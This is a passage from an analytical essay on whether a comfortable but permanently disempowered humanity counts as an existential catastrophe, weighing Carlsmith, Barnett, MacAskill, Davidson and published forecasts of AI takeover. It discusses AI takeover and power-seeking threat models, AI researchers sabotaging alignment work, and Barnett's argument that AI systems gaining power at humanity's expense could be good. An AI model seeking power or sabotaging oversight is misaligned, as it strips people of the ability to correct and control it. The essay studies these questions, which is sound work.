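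The loss must also be permanent, or nearly so. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, spends 500 of them without influence and then recovers everything, it loses 0.05 per cent of that time. It might not recover everything, because the AI systems could have used up a great deal in the meantime. Permanence need not be certain, since a 1 per cent chance of escape still leaves about 99 per cent of the loss, at least in the first row of the table. The household future is described as permanent, but in a real case somebody would have to show that the loss was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki pointed out that heavy delegation is not enough to show this.

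### From lost influence to catastrophe

People in the household future always have enough, which rules out the hardship and extinction that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Their remaining claim is that humanity would lose enormous potential even if the quality of life never fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Ord's book, but their standard is narrower than his. They judge outcomes by human preferences and worry about an economy that serves "human-irrelevant goals". But a goal can be irrelevant to humans and still be worth achieving. A whale's goals, for example, are presumably worth achieving for the whale.

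Their argument therefore gives good reason to think that humans would lose nearly everything they might have directed. To conclude that the future would lose nearly all its value, they also need the premise that AI systems would put the resources to much worse use. They have some grounds for this premise, since on their account competition determines which AI systems and goals spread, regardless of whether the goals are worthwhile. They also mention Bostrom's later fear of a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has eliminated consciousness, which he called a "Disneyland with no children".

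The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith stated the missing premise openly and put a number on it. In a report that he made public in April 2021, he estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. In the fifth, AI systems permanently disempower almost all of humanity. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, and he gave it 95 per cent, while admitting that he had not thought about it very much. The total is

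0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 per cent.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. If the last step in the original calculation were 50 per cent instead of 95, the total would fall from about 5 per cent to 2.7 per cent.

Carlsmith defended the step mainly by doubting that sufficiently intelligent minds will all come to want what is good, which is a common reason for optimism. He pointed out that an AI system built to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets cleverer, even if it fully understands what people mean by a good move. He allowed that there were other grounds for hope, since advanced systems might have reasons to cooperate with others, be conscious, enjoy their existence or share some human values. He did not examine these in detail, so the 95 per cent is an informed first guess about a question he mostly left open.

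His figure also doesn't apply directly to the household future. By his sixth step, AI systems have already sought power against their makers' wishes and caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, which is some evidence about what they are like. A slow failure can happen without any system disobeying anyone, and in the household future the systems leave ten billion people living well. This makes it somewhat more likely that they care about something of value.

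Comfort is only weak evidence that this future is not a catastrophe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that AI systems with even a slight regard for human welfare would give people a very good life, because doing so would take so little of their matter and computing power. The same systems may still do serious harm to human interests when pursuing their other goals. The chance that the household future is a catastrophe is probably below 95 per cent, but comfort alone is not a reason to put it far below that.

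Carlsmith chose to write about unintentional disempowerment. He worried that people would lose control before they understood what was at stake. He thought that sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, and he did not claim that humans have a deep right to rule whatever they build.

### The case for an AI civilisation

On 30 January 2025, the day Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asked whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view. He had in mind a future in which people lose relative power but keep their property and legal rights.

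Barnett also used the example of the aristocracy, but to make a moral point. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and most people don't regard the aristocrats' decline as a tragedy. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people, who mattered too, ended up better off.

Barnett applied both points to AI. People might live well as their share of power declined, and AI systems may be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. Parents generally think it is good for children to grow up and pursue their own aims, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully, and he thought AI systems with their own aims should have the same chance.

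Barnett also appealed to preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, whoever has them. On this view, the boundary between biological and silicon minds looks arbitrary. He found it more plausible to draw the line between beings that feel and beings that do not, which does not neatly separate humans from machines. He concluded that a flourishing AI civilisation might be worth aiming for even if humans were relatively powerless in it.

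This conflicts less with the usual definitions than it seems to. Greaves writes that if another kind of intelligent, sentient being replaced humans as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even an AI that felt nothing could bring about a good future by creating many other beings with good lives. Barnett and a strict follower of Greaves could agree on the definition and disagree only about which row of the table is likely.

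An obvious reply is that nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything. Nobody seriously doubted that the people who gained from the aristocracy's decline could suffer and enjoy themselves, but no test can settle whether machines can. Carlsmith wrote that we have very little idea how to tell which artificial systems deserve which kinds of moral concern.

However, this uncertainty does not automatically favour humans when futures are compared by expected value. If there is a one in five chance that the AI systems have excellent lives, and otherwise there are no minds among the stars, then on the invented figures above the household future is worth about 100,000 units, the same as what people stood to lose. A further one in five chance that the systems suffer would take away 40,000 units, leaving a loss of 40 per cent. A sceptic about AI feelings therefore cannot rely on uncertainty alone,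 and needs to argue that good lives for the machines are quite unlikely or that miserable ones are fairly likely.

The critic can also ask whether AI systems' aims would be worth having. The merchants and workers who gained power from aristocrats wanted schools for their children, decent food and a vote, all of which an aristocrat could recognise as good. An AI system's aims come from its training and from whatever competition rewards, and it might feel great satisfaction at covering a galaxy in identical clocks. A preference utilitarian has to count this as a success, but someone who thinks a good life needs friendship, knowledge or beauty would see little to admire in it.

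Barnett's comparison with children is weakest here. Children share their parents' biology and usually many of their values, which is largely why parents are comfortable letting them become independent. Parents also keep their own vote, and they would feel differently if their grown children took permanent control of everything outside the home.

Another difference is that the commoners already existed and had claims on the people who ruled them. Most of the AI systems that would fill other galaxies don't exist yet, and on a person-affecting view, nobody wrongs them by never building them. Barnett can still argue that existing systems should be treated fairly, but his case for a vast future civilisation is much stronger if creating happy beings makes the world better.

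But the critic cannot reject that idea without undermining the argument for catastrophe, which also relies on it. If nothing is lost when happy AI systems never exist, it is hard to see why something is lost when happy humans never settle other star systems. To count only the second as a loss, the critic must identify something especially valuable about human lives, or about lives that closely resemble them.

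In a slow failure, nobody asks for humanity's consent, and it is unclear who would be entitled to give it. Even if all ten billion people approved the household future in a referendum, they would be deciding for every later generation, none of which could reverse the decision. Every generation binds its successors to some extent, by leaving them debts and borders, but the successors can usually renegotiate these terms. Barnett's side can fairly answer that keeping conscious AI systems subordinate forever would also impose a permanent arrangement on beings who never agreed to it.

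The point about consent is a strong reason to postpone anything irreversible, which is close to what Carlsmith wanted. It is a weaker reason to call the household future an existential catastrophe, because a future nobody agreed to could still turn out extremely well. It could justify that label if humanity's self-government were enormously valuable in itself. Greaves leaves this open, noting that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe.

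### Between extinction and a good future

On forums about AI risk, "permanent disempowerment" has become a separate category for futures that are neither extinction nor a success. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats such a future as the likely result if AI development continues on its present course and soon reaches AGI. People would have whatever quality of life modest resources can buy, which could be very high, but they would get only a tiny part of the "cosmic endowment", all the matter and energy that a civilisation could eventually reach. On this view, the outcome still depends on how the transition goes, since people might die out during it or secure a larger share.

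The category of permanent disempowerment is useful because it keeps people from counting a comfortable but powerless humanity as either saved or dead, but its definition varies. One commenter defined it as a future in which beings who began as humans can never develop to match the superintelligences that began as AI. By that standard, people in the household future might avoid disempowerment if each of them could become as capable as any machine, although it is hard to imagine people that capable staying at home with no influence.

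The same commenter warned that people assign too much probability to the category. It can appeal both to people who want to believe that humanity will survive, even in a reduced condition, and to people who doubt that AI systems would share the universe with powerless humans. "Humanity survives" and "humanity is doomed to permanent disempowerment" may then describe the same outcome in opposite tones.

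The commenter proposed an exercise that forbids the middle category, permanent disempowerment. Someone who gives extinction 20 per cent, permanent disempowerment 60 per cent and a good future 20 per cent must then divide the 60 per cent between the other two. To move it to the good future, they have to explain why powerful AI systems would give people a large share of the universe. To move it to extinction, they have to explain why the systems would not spare people even a little. The exercise makes people say which of their reasons they actually believe, but it does not show that the middle outcome is unlikely, since small acts of generosity are common and large ones are rare.

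Ord's term "desired dystopia" covers futures that people want although they could have had something far better. A contributor to another forum discussion imagined humanity deciding that nature should run its course. People become Earth's caretakers, never settle other planets, and stay happy for a very long time. Unlike the people in the household future, they chose this themselves, but the loss to the rest of the universe could be just as great. So residents' approval of their situation can't settle whether it is a catastrophe in Ord's sense.

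### How much a mediocre future loses

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) introduces Better Futures, a series of essays that MacAskill released in August 2025 with the research organisation Forethought. He thinks that if humanity survives, its future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been.

The series uses a simple model in which the value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. The best feasible future counts as 100 per cent. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a surviving future is worth 10 per cent of the best, the expected value is 8 per cent. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* notes that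 improving surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

The household future is hard to place in this model because its people survive, but MacAskill mentions permanent disempowerment by "valueless AIs" alongside failing to survive. If the AI systems produce nothing of value, the household future is nearly as poor as extinction on his scale. If they do produce something of value, it is one of many disappointing futures in which somebody survives.

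*No Easy Eutopia*, another essay in the series, defines a eutopia as a future with at least 90 per cent of the best feasible value, and a mostly-great future as one with at least 50 per cent. On the "no easy eutopia" view, only a narrow range of futures are even mostly great. Forethought adds that common-sense utopias would miss almost all their potential. For example, a world of peace, wealth and freedom might still leave most of the stars unused, or fill them with mistreated beings.

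If this is right, the household future falls far short of the best, but so do most futures in which people stay in charge, so there is less to lose. If futures run by people would be worth 10 per cent of the best on average, losing control would lower that by at most 10 percentage points, unless the AI systems do active harm. This could still be an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense. A household future worth 0.001 per cent of the best would destroy 99.99 per cent of the value expected under human control. But AI systems that achieved 6 per cent would destroy only 40 per cent of it, which is too little to count even under her more lenient threshold of 50 per cent. To avoid a catastrophe, AI systems would need to achieve half of what people would probably have achieved, or a tenth if the threshold is 90 per cent, which may be a rather low standard.

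A critic of human influence could therefore use the Better Futures essays to argue that people have little to offer, but MacAskill's own recommendation supports preserving that influence. He suggests working towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, rather than aiming at one fixed picture of the ideal. People who still have influence might discover that they have treated animals or AI systems terribly, and stop. In the household future, they could make the same discovery but change nothing outside their own homes. AI systems might correct their own mistakes, but only if they wanted to.

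### The premises that yield a catastrophe

On Greaves's definition, the household future is an existential catastrophe if all four premises in the table are true.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The loss of influence is permanent, or very probably so | People suffer a long setback and may recover most of what they lost |
| With their influence, people would have had a fair chance of a far larger or better future | Little is lost beyond what the living lose by not being in charge |
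| It is a loss if good lives never come to exist | Empty galaxies harm nobody |
| AI systems make much less of the universe than people probably would have made | There is no catastrophe, and there may even be a great gain |

The third and fourth premises are the most disputed. Barnett rejects the fourth, or at least thinks nobody has established it, while Carlsmith was 95 per cent confident of a similar claim about a more hostile scenario. Someone who believes that humanity's self-government has enormous value in itself needs neither premise to call the household future a catastrophe, even if the machines are happy.

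## How the judgment changes the urgency

Someone who has decided how bad a comfortable but powerless future would be still has to decide how much effort to spend preventing it. People who work on slow failure have less time to work on other dangers, such as engineered viruses or nuclear war. A common way to compare such dangers is by expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be.

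### Expected loss

Suppose a severity scale runs from 0, for a good future in which people keep their influence, to 1, for human extinction. Let d be the severity of lasting comfortable disempowerment. Someone who thinks Ana has lost very little might set d at 0.1, while someone who thinks humanity would have lost nearly everything it could have achieved might set it at 0.9.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that extinction has a 3 per cent chance and comfortable disempowerment a 12 per cent chance. Then

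expected loss = 0.03 × 1 + 0.12 × d

If d is 0.1, the total is 0.042 and comfortable disempowerment makes up about 29 per cent of it. If d is 0.9, the total is 0.138 and the share is about 78 per cent. The two dangers contribute equally when d is 0.25, because disempowerment is four times as likely as extinction. On these figures, someone who thinks extinction is three times as bad as disempowerment would still find disempowerment the bigger problem.

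Many people will be unsure about d. Someone who finds 0.1 and 0.9 equally plausible could use the average, 0.5, which gives a share of 67 per cent. But averaging works only if both values express loss in the same units, which is doubtful when one is based only on people now alive and the other on everyone who might ever live. The value of d could also be negative or greater than 1, depending on what AI systems do with the rest of the universe.

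So far the example assumes that the comfort lasts. Let q be the chance that it does, and suppose that if it fails the result is as bad as extinction. The severity of disempowerment is then

q × d + (1 − q) × 1

The table gives disempowerment's share of expected loss.

| | Comfort certain to last | Five chances in six | Even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1 | 29% | 50% | 69% |
| d = 0.5 | 67% | 70% | 75% |
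| d = 0.9 | 78% | 79% | 79% |

For someone who puts d at 0.1, learning that the comfort has only an even chance of lasting raises the share from 29 to 69 per cent. That is most of the increase they would see if they changed their moral judgment and put d at 0.9. Someone who puts d at 0.9 to begin with has little reason to care whether the comfort lasts, since the share hardly changes. The evidence about land, pensions and oil states therefore matters most to people who find the comfortable future almost acceptable.

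The figures in the last two columns depend on how bad a failure would be. Poverty that people survive is less bad than extinction, and many people think the same of a collapse that comes after a thousand good years. If a failure had severity 0.5 instead of 1, the 69 per cent would fall to 55 per cent.

### What published forecasts count

It is hard to replace the invented probabilities with real ones, because most forecasts either combine extinction with disempowerment or leave disempowerment out.

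In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

The word "similarly" leaves each person to judge whether comfortable disempowerment is bad enough to count. Two researchers who both accept the example's figures of 3 and 12 per cent could therefore give different answers, one saying 3 per cent and the other 15 per cent.

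Wording also affected the answers in ways unrelated to morality. AI Impacts asked a different group how likely the same outcome was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI. This narrower event can't be more probable, but the median answer was 10 per cent instead of 5. Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, and AI Impacts warned that AI experts are not necessarily good forecasters.

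The organisers of an event at Harvard later put a version of the question to their audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent before the event. Most of the difference from the 2023 mean probably comes from who chose to attend, though AI had also advanced a great deal in the meantime.

People who work on slow failure often give combined figures too. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud estimated a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January 2026 essay by one of Duvenaud's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*, says that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", quickly or gradually, and that this could be more likely than not. Neither estimate separates out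 the chance that people lose control but go on living well.

In September 2026, Axios listed several well-known estimates of the chance of AI doom, including about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei for a "catastrophic outcome". Because definitions of doom differ, these figures don't show who is most worried. Hinton called all such numbers wild guesses. Barnett's estimates in a 2023 forum discussion, *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, depended heavily on the definition. He put the chance that AI would suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone in single digits, but gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods.

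Forecasts that count only deaths have the opposite problem. They leave out a future in which everyone lives comfortably but has no influence, which has the same effect as setting d to 0. In May and June 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability by 2100 as 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

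The same experts answered one question that bears on influence. The median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This forecast is relevant because people can lose political rights while their incomes rise. But voters and protesters have often restored democracy, so the forecast is weak evidence about permanent disempowerment.

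In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to put deaths and lost freedom on one scale. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The worst of five levels, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. The experts put the chance that the centralisation of power would cause a catastrophic outcome at more than 10 per cent, even with practical safeguards. An expert might have had the $100 billion in mind, so this figure is not the chance of lock-in. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Even 100 million is only a little over 1 per cent of the people now alive, so someone with a d of 0.9 would find both comparisons far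 too mild.

### Two forecasts that separate the outcomes

In May 2023 Fortune quoted Christiano as seeing perhaps a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level, but a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a takeover in which many or most people die. A reader who remembered only the first figure might have thought he gave humanity even odds of dying.

In *My views on "doom"*, published on 27 April 2023, Christiano had already distinguished dying from having a bad future. He wrote that an AI takeover need not kill people and "may not even be an objectively terrible future", though he expected it to be pretty bad on average. The table below is based on his probabilities, as set out in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*. The third row is the difference between his 22 per cent for takeover and his 11 per cent for a takeover that kills most people.

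| Outcome within ten years of building powerful AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| An AI takeover in which most people die | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| An AI takeover in which most people are still alive | 11% |
| Humanity ruins its future some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total: humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | 46% |

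Most people survive in the third and fourth rows, which add up to 26 per cent. If mass death has a severity of 1, the expected loss is about 0.23 when those outcomes have a severity of 0.1, and 0.43 when they have a severity of 0.9. Two readers who accept every number in the table can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two on how bad Christiano's "doom" is. But the 26 per cent is not his estimate for comfortable disempowerment, because a permanent dystopia could be miserable, and some survivors of a takeover might have barely enough to live on. He described all his figures as best guesses.

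A more recent forecast, Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, assumes that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power. It estimates about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction and puts expected deaths at about half of the people then alive. Many survive in this forecast because even slight concern for people might be enough for the AI systems to spare them, which would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. One reader who accepted this reasoning still put the chance of even slight concern at only 10 to 15 per cent.

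The post also contains the claim that moderate disagreements about these numbers should not much change what people do. Raising the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10 to 90 per cent, for example, should make little difference, because humanity would lose control either way and the future would probably be much less good. This follows if d is high, but not if it is low. Suppose, more cheerfully than the post does, that all takeovers without extinction leave people comfortable. The expected loss from a takeover is then

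e + (1 − e) × d

where e is the chance of extinction. With d at 0.9, raising e from 10 to 90 per cent raises the loss only from 0.91 to 0.99. With d at 0.1, the loss rises from 0.19 to 0.91, almost five times as much. Someone who thinks comfort makes up for most of the lost influence should care a great deal about whether AI systems would spare people, and might want researchers to work on making that more likely.

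The forecast is of limited use for slow failure because its definition of takeover excludes power that AI systems acquire by trading honestly with people. In the gradual accounts, AI systems would acquire much of their power this way.

### Whether the problem can wait

Even a large expected loss may not call for work now. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests postponing most of it. People may notice an AI takeover or a coup too late to stop it, and the AI systems or the plotters will fight anyone who tries. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to see what was going wrong. They would then understand the problem much better than anyone can today, and could use powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone faced absolute disempowerment, everyone would have a very strong reason to prevent it.

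The version of slow failure that Davidson finds most distinctive requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned without seeking power, and he adds that this condition may not last. By then, people could have millions of AI researchers working on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If those researchers were trustworthy enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next and the misalignment would shrink. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power. He allows that the condition might persist anyway, perhaps because alignment becomes harder as AI takes on more complex work.

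In rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than the main alternatives. That would also lower the priority. If the 12 per cent in the first example stood only for that scenario, and a reader cut it to 1.2 per cent, its share of expected loss with d at 0.9 would fall from 78 to about 26 per cent. But one of the alternatives is rule by a small elite, and if that elite provided for everyone else, nearly all of humanity would still be comfortable and powerless. Davidson's guess therefore affects the forecast of who ends up with power more than the outlook for an ordinary family.

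Comfort weakens the argument for waiting, because people have a strong incentive to resist absolute disempowerment only once they expect hardship. Davidson recognises this when making the best case for the other side. He imagines a sceptic asking why the elites don't get together and stop the process, and answers that the elites are not going to die, so their selfish incentives are weak. Duvenaud expects the early years to look "really good for the average human", with better and cheaper services, and politicians whose AI advisers help them represent voters better. Anyone campaigning to slow the process would be asking people to give up things they enjoy.

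This affects the probability in the calculation, which has to account for people's resistance. Suppose comfortable disempowerment would have a 60 per cent chance if nobody resisted, and that resistance succeeds four times out of five. The probability is then 12 per cent, as in the example. If prosperity makes people complacent and resistance succeeds only three times out of five, the probability doubles to 24 per cent. So pleasant conditions may both lead people to judge d to be lower and make disempowerment more likely.

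There may also be no clear alarm. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, though these were already on the market. Governments can evidently act quickly against a particular dangerous product, but a gradual loss of control may not involve one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to survive. Hunger would be a clear alarm, but it would come after people had lost the leverage their jobs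 gave them.

Noticing the danger also doesn't guarantee that people can stop it. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that AI will never take anyone's job, win elections, and then find that competition with other countries leaves them no workable way to keep that promise. Davidson imagines elites facing a similar problem when two countries agree to hold back. Neither can trust the other's AI systems without inspecting how their developers trained them, and neither will let the other's inspectors in.

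The objection that worries people most is that they could lose the means to respond before they feel any harm. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The gang frightens witnesses and bribes police officers, so each crime makes the next one harder to prosecute. A community needs to recognise a threat, agree on a response and carry it out, and such a spiral can damage any of these abilities. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could damage the ability to agree on a response, by giving states unprecedented influence over culture and so making it harder for people to organise.

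The essay's most useful idea is that the point of no return usually comes well before the worst harm. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of capacity to reverse its dependence on AI, and needs 20. Each year its capacity shrinks by 10 per cent and the amount it needs grows by 10 per cent. After eight years both are about 43, and from then on it can no longer reverse its dependence. Its people still have over two-fifths of their original capacity and may be richer than ever. If they had waited to act until they had lost half their capacity, they would have had less than a year and a half left. The figures are invented, but any society whose capacity falls while its task grows will face a similar deadline, and will find it hard to tell when that deadline is.

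Still, spirals often stop. The essay's examples include HIV and cults, which suit its argument because the victims often cannot recover by themselves. In the 1980s, federal prosecutors broke much of the Mafia's power in New York, where it had bribed and frightened people for decades. But those prosecutors were an outside authority, and humanity as a whole has none to call on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI's role in society will keep growing without people challenging it. This criticism is fair to any model that simply extends a trend, but less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to resist and give reasons why they might fail.

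Davidson's plan also requires some work now, because people can respond later only if they are still able to and somebody is watching. Sienicki and Sienicki define the danger as permanently losing the means to regain influence, so a government that intends to wait should check whether it can still change course. It could, for example, run a tax office without its AI systems for a week each year and treat a failure as a warning, even if taxpayers were satisfied with the service. Such drills cost little and would be worthwhile even for someone who puts d at 0.1, since they also guard against the loss of material comfort.

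### How 80,000 Hours rates the problem

80,000 Hours calls gradual disempowerment potentially very important and wants more people to work on it. But it does not rank the problem numerically, and it labels its review "exploratory". 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, partly because they are hard to separate from the danger of power-seeking AI and from the question of whether digital minds matter morally.

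80,000 Hours lists four reasons for thinking the problem less pressing. The first is that people who avoid the other dangers of AI may have advanced systems that solve this one for them. The second is that disempowerment may be very unlikely to end in existential catastrophe if no AI is scheming. Both lower the probability. The third is that losing control might not be a catastrophe at all, because the resulting future could be as good as the alternatives or nearly so, which would mean a low d. 80,000 Hours gives this some weight, and says that people who flourish under benevolent AI could be living in something like a utopia. But it fears that humanity will hand over control by accident, in a way few people would endorse, and leave the future to systems without experiences or to ruthless competition between digital agents.

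Expected loss leaves out the fourth reason, that there may be no good solutions. Suppose d is 0.9, so that disempowerment makes up 78 per cent of the loss in the first example. If a year of work on extinction removes 1 per cent of that risk, it prevents 0.0003 units of expected loss. If nobody knows what to do about disempowerment, and a year of work removes only 0.1 per cent of the risk, it prevents about 0.0001. The extra year should then go to extinction, even though disempowerment accounts for most of the expected loss.

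A year of research could change this comparison by finding something that works. 80,000 Hours guesses that research into the problem is the best way to help for now. It thinks people with backgrounds in history, economics, philosophy and political science could contribute, along with those in machine learning. It expects AI governance and policy jobs to become important later, once researchers know more about which scenarios to prevent.
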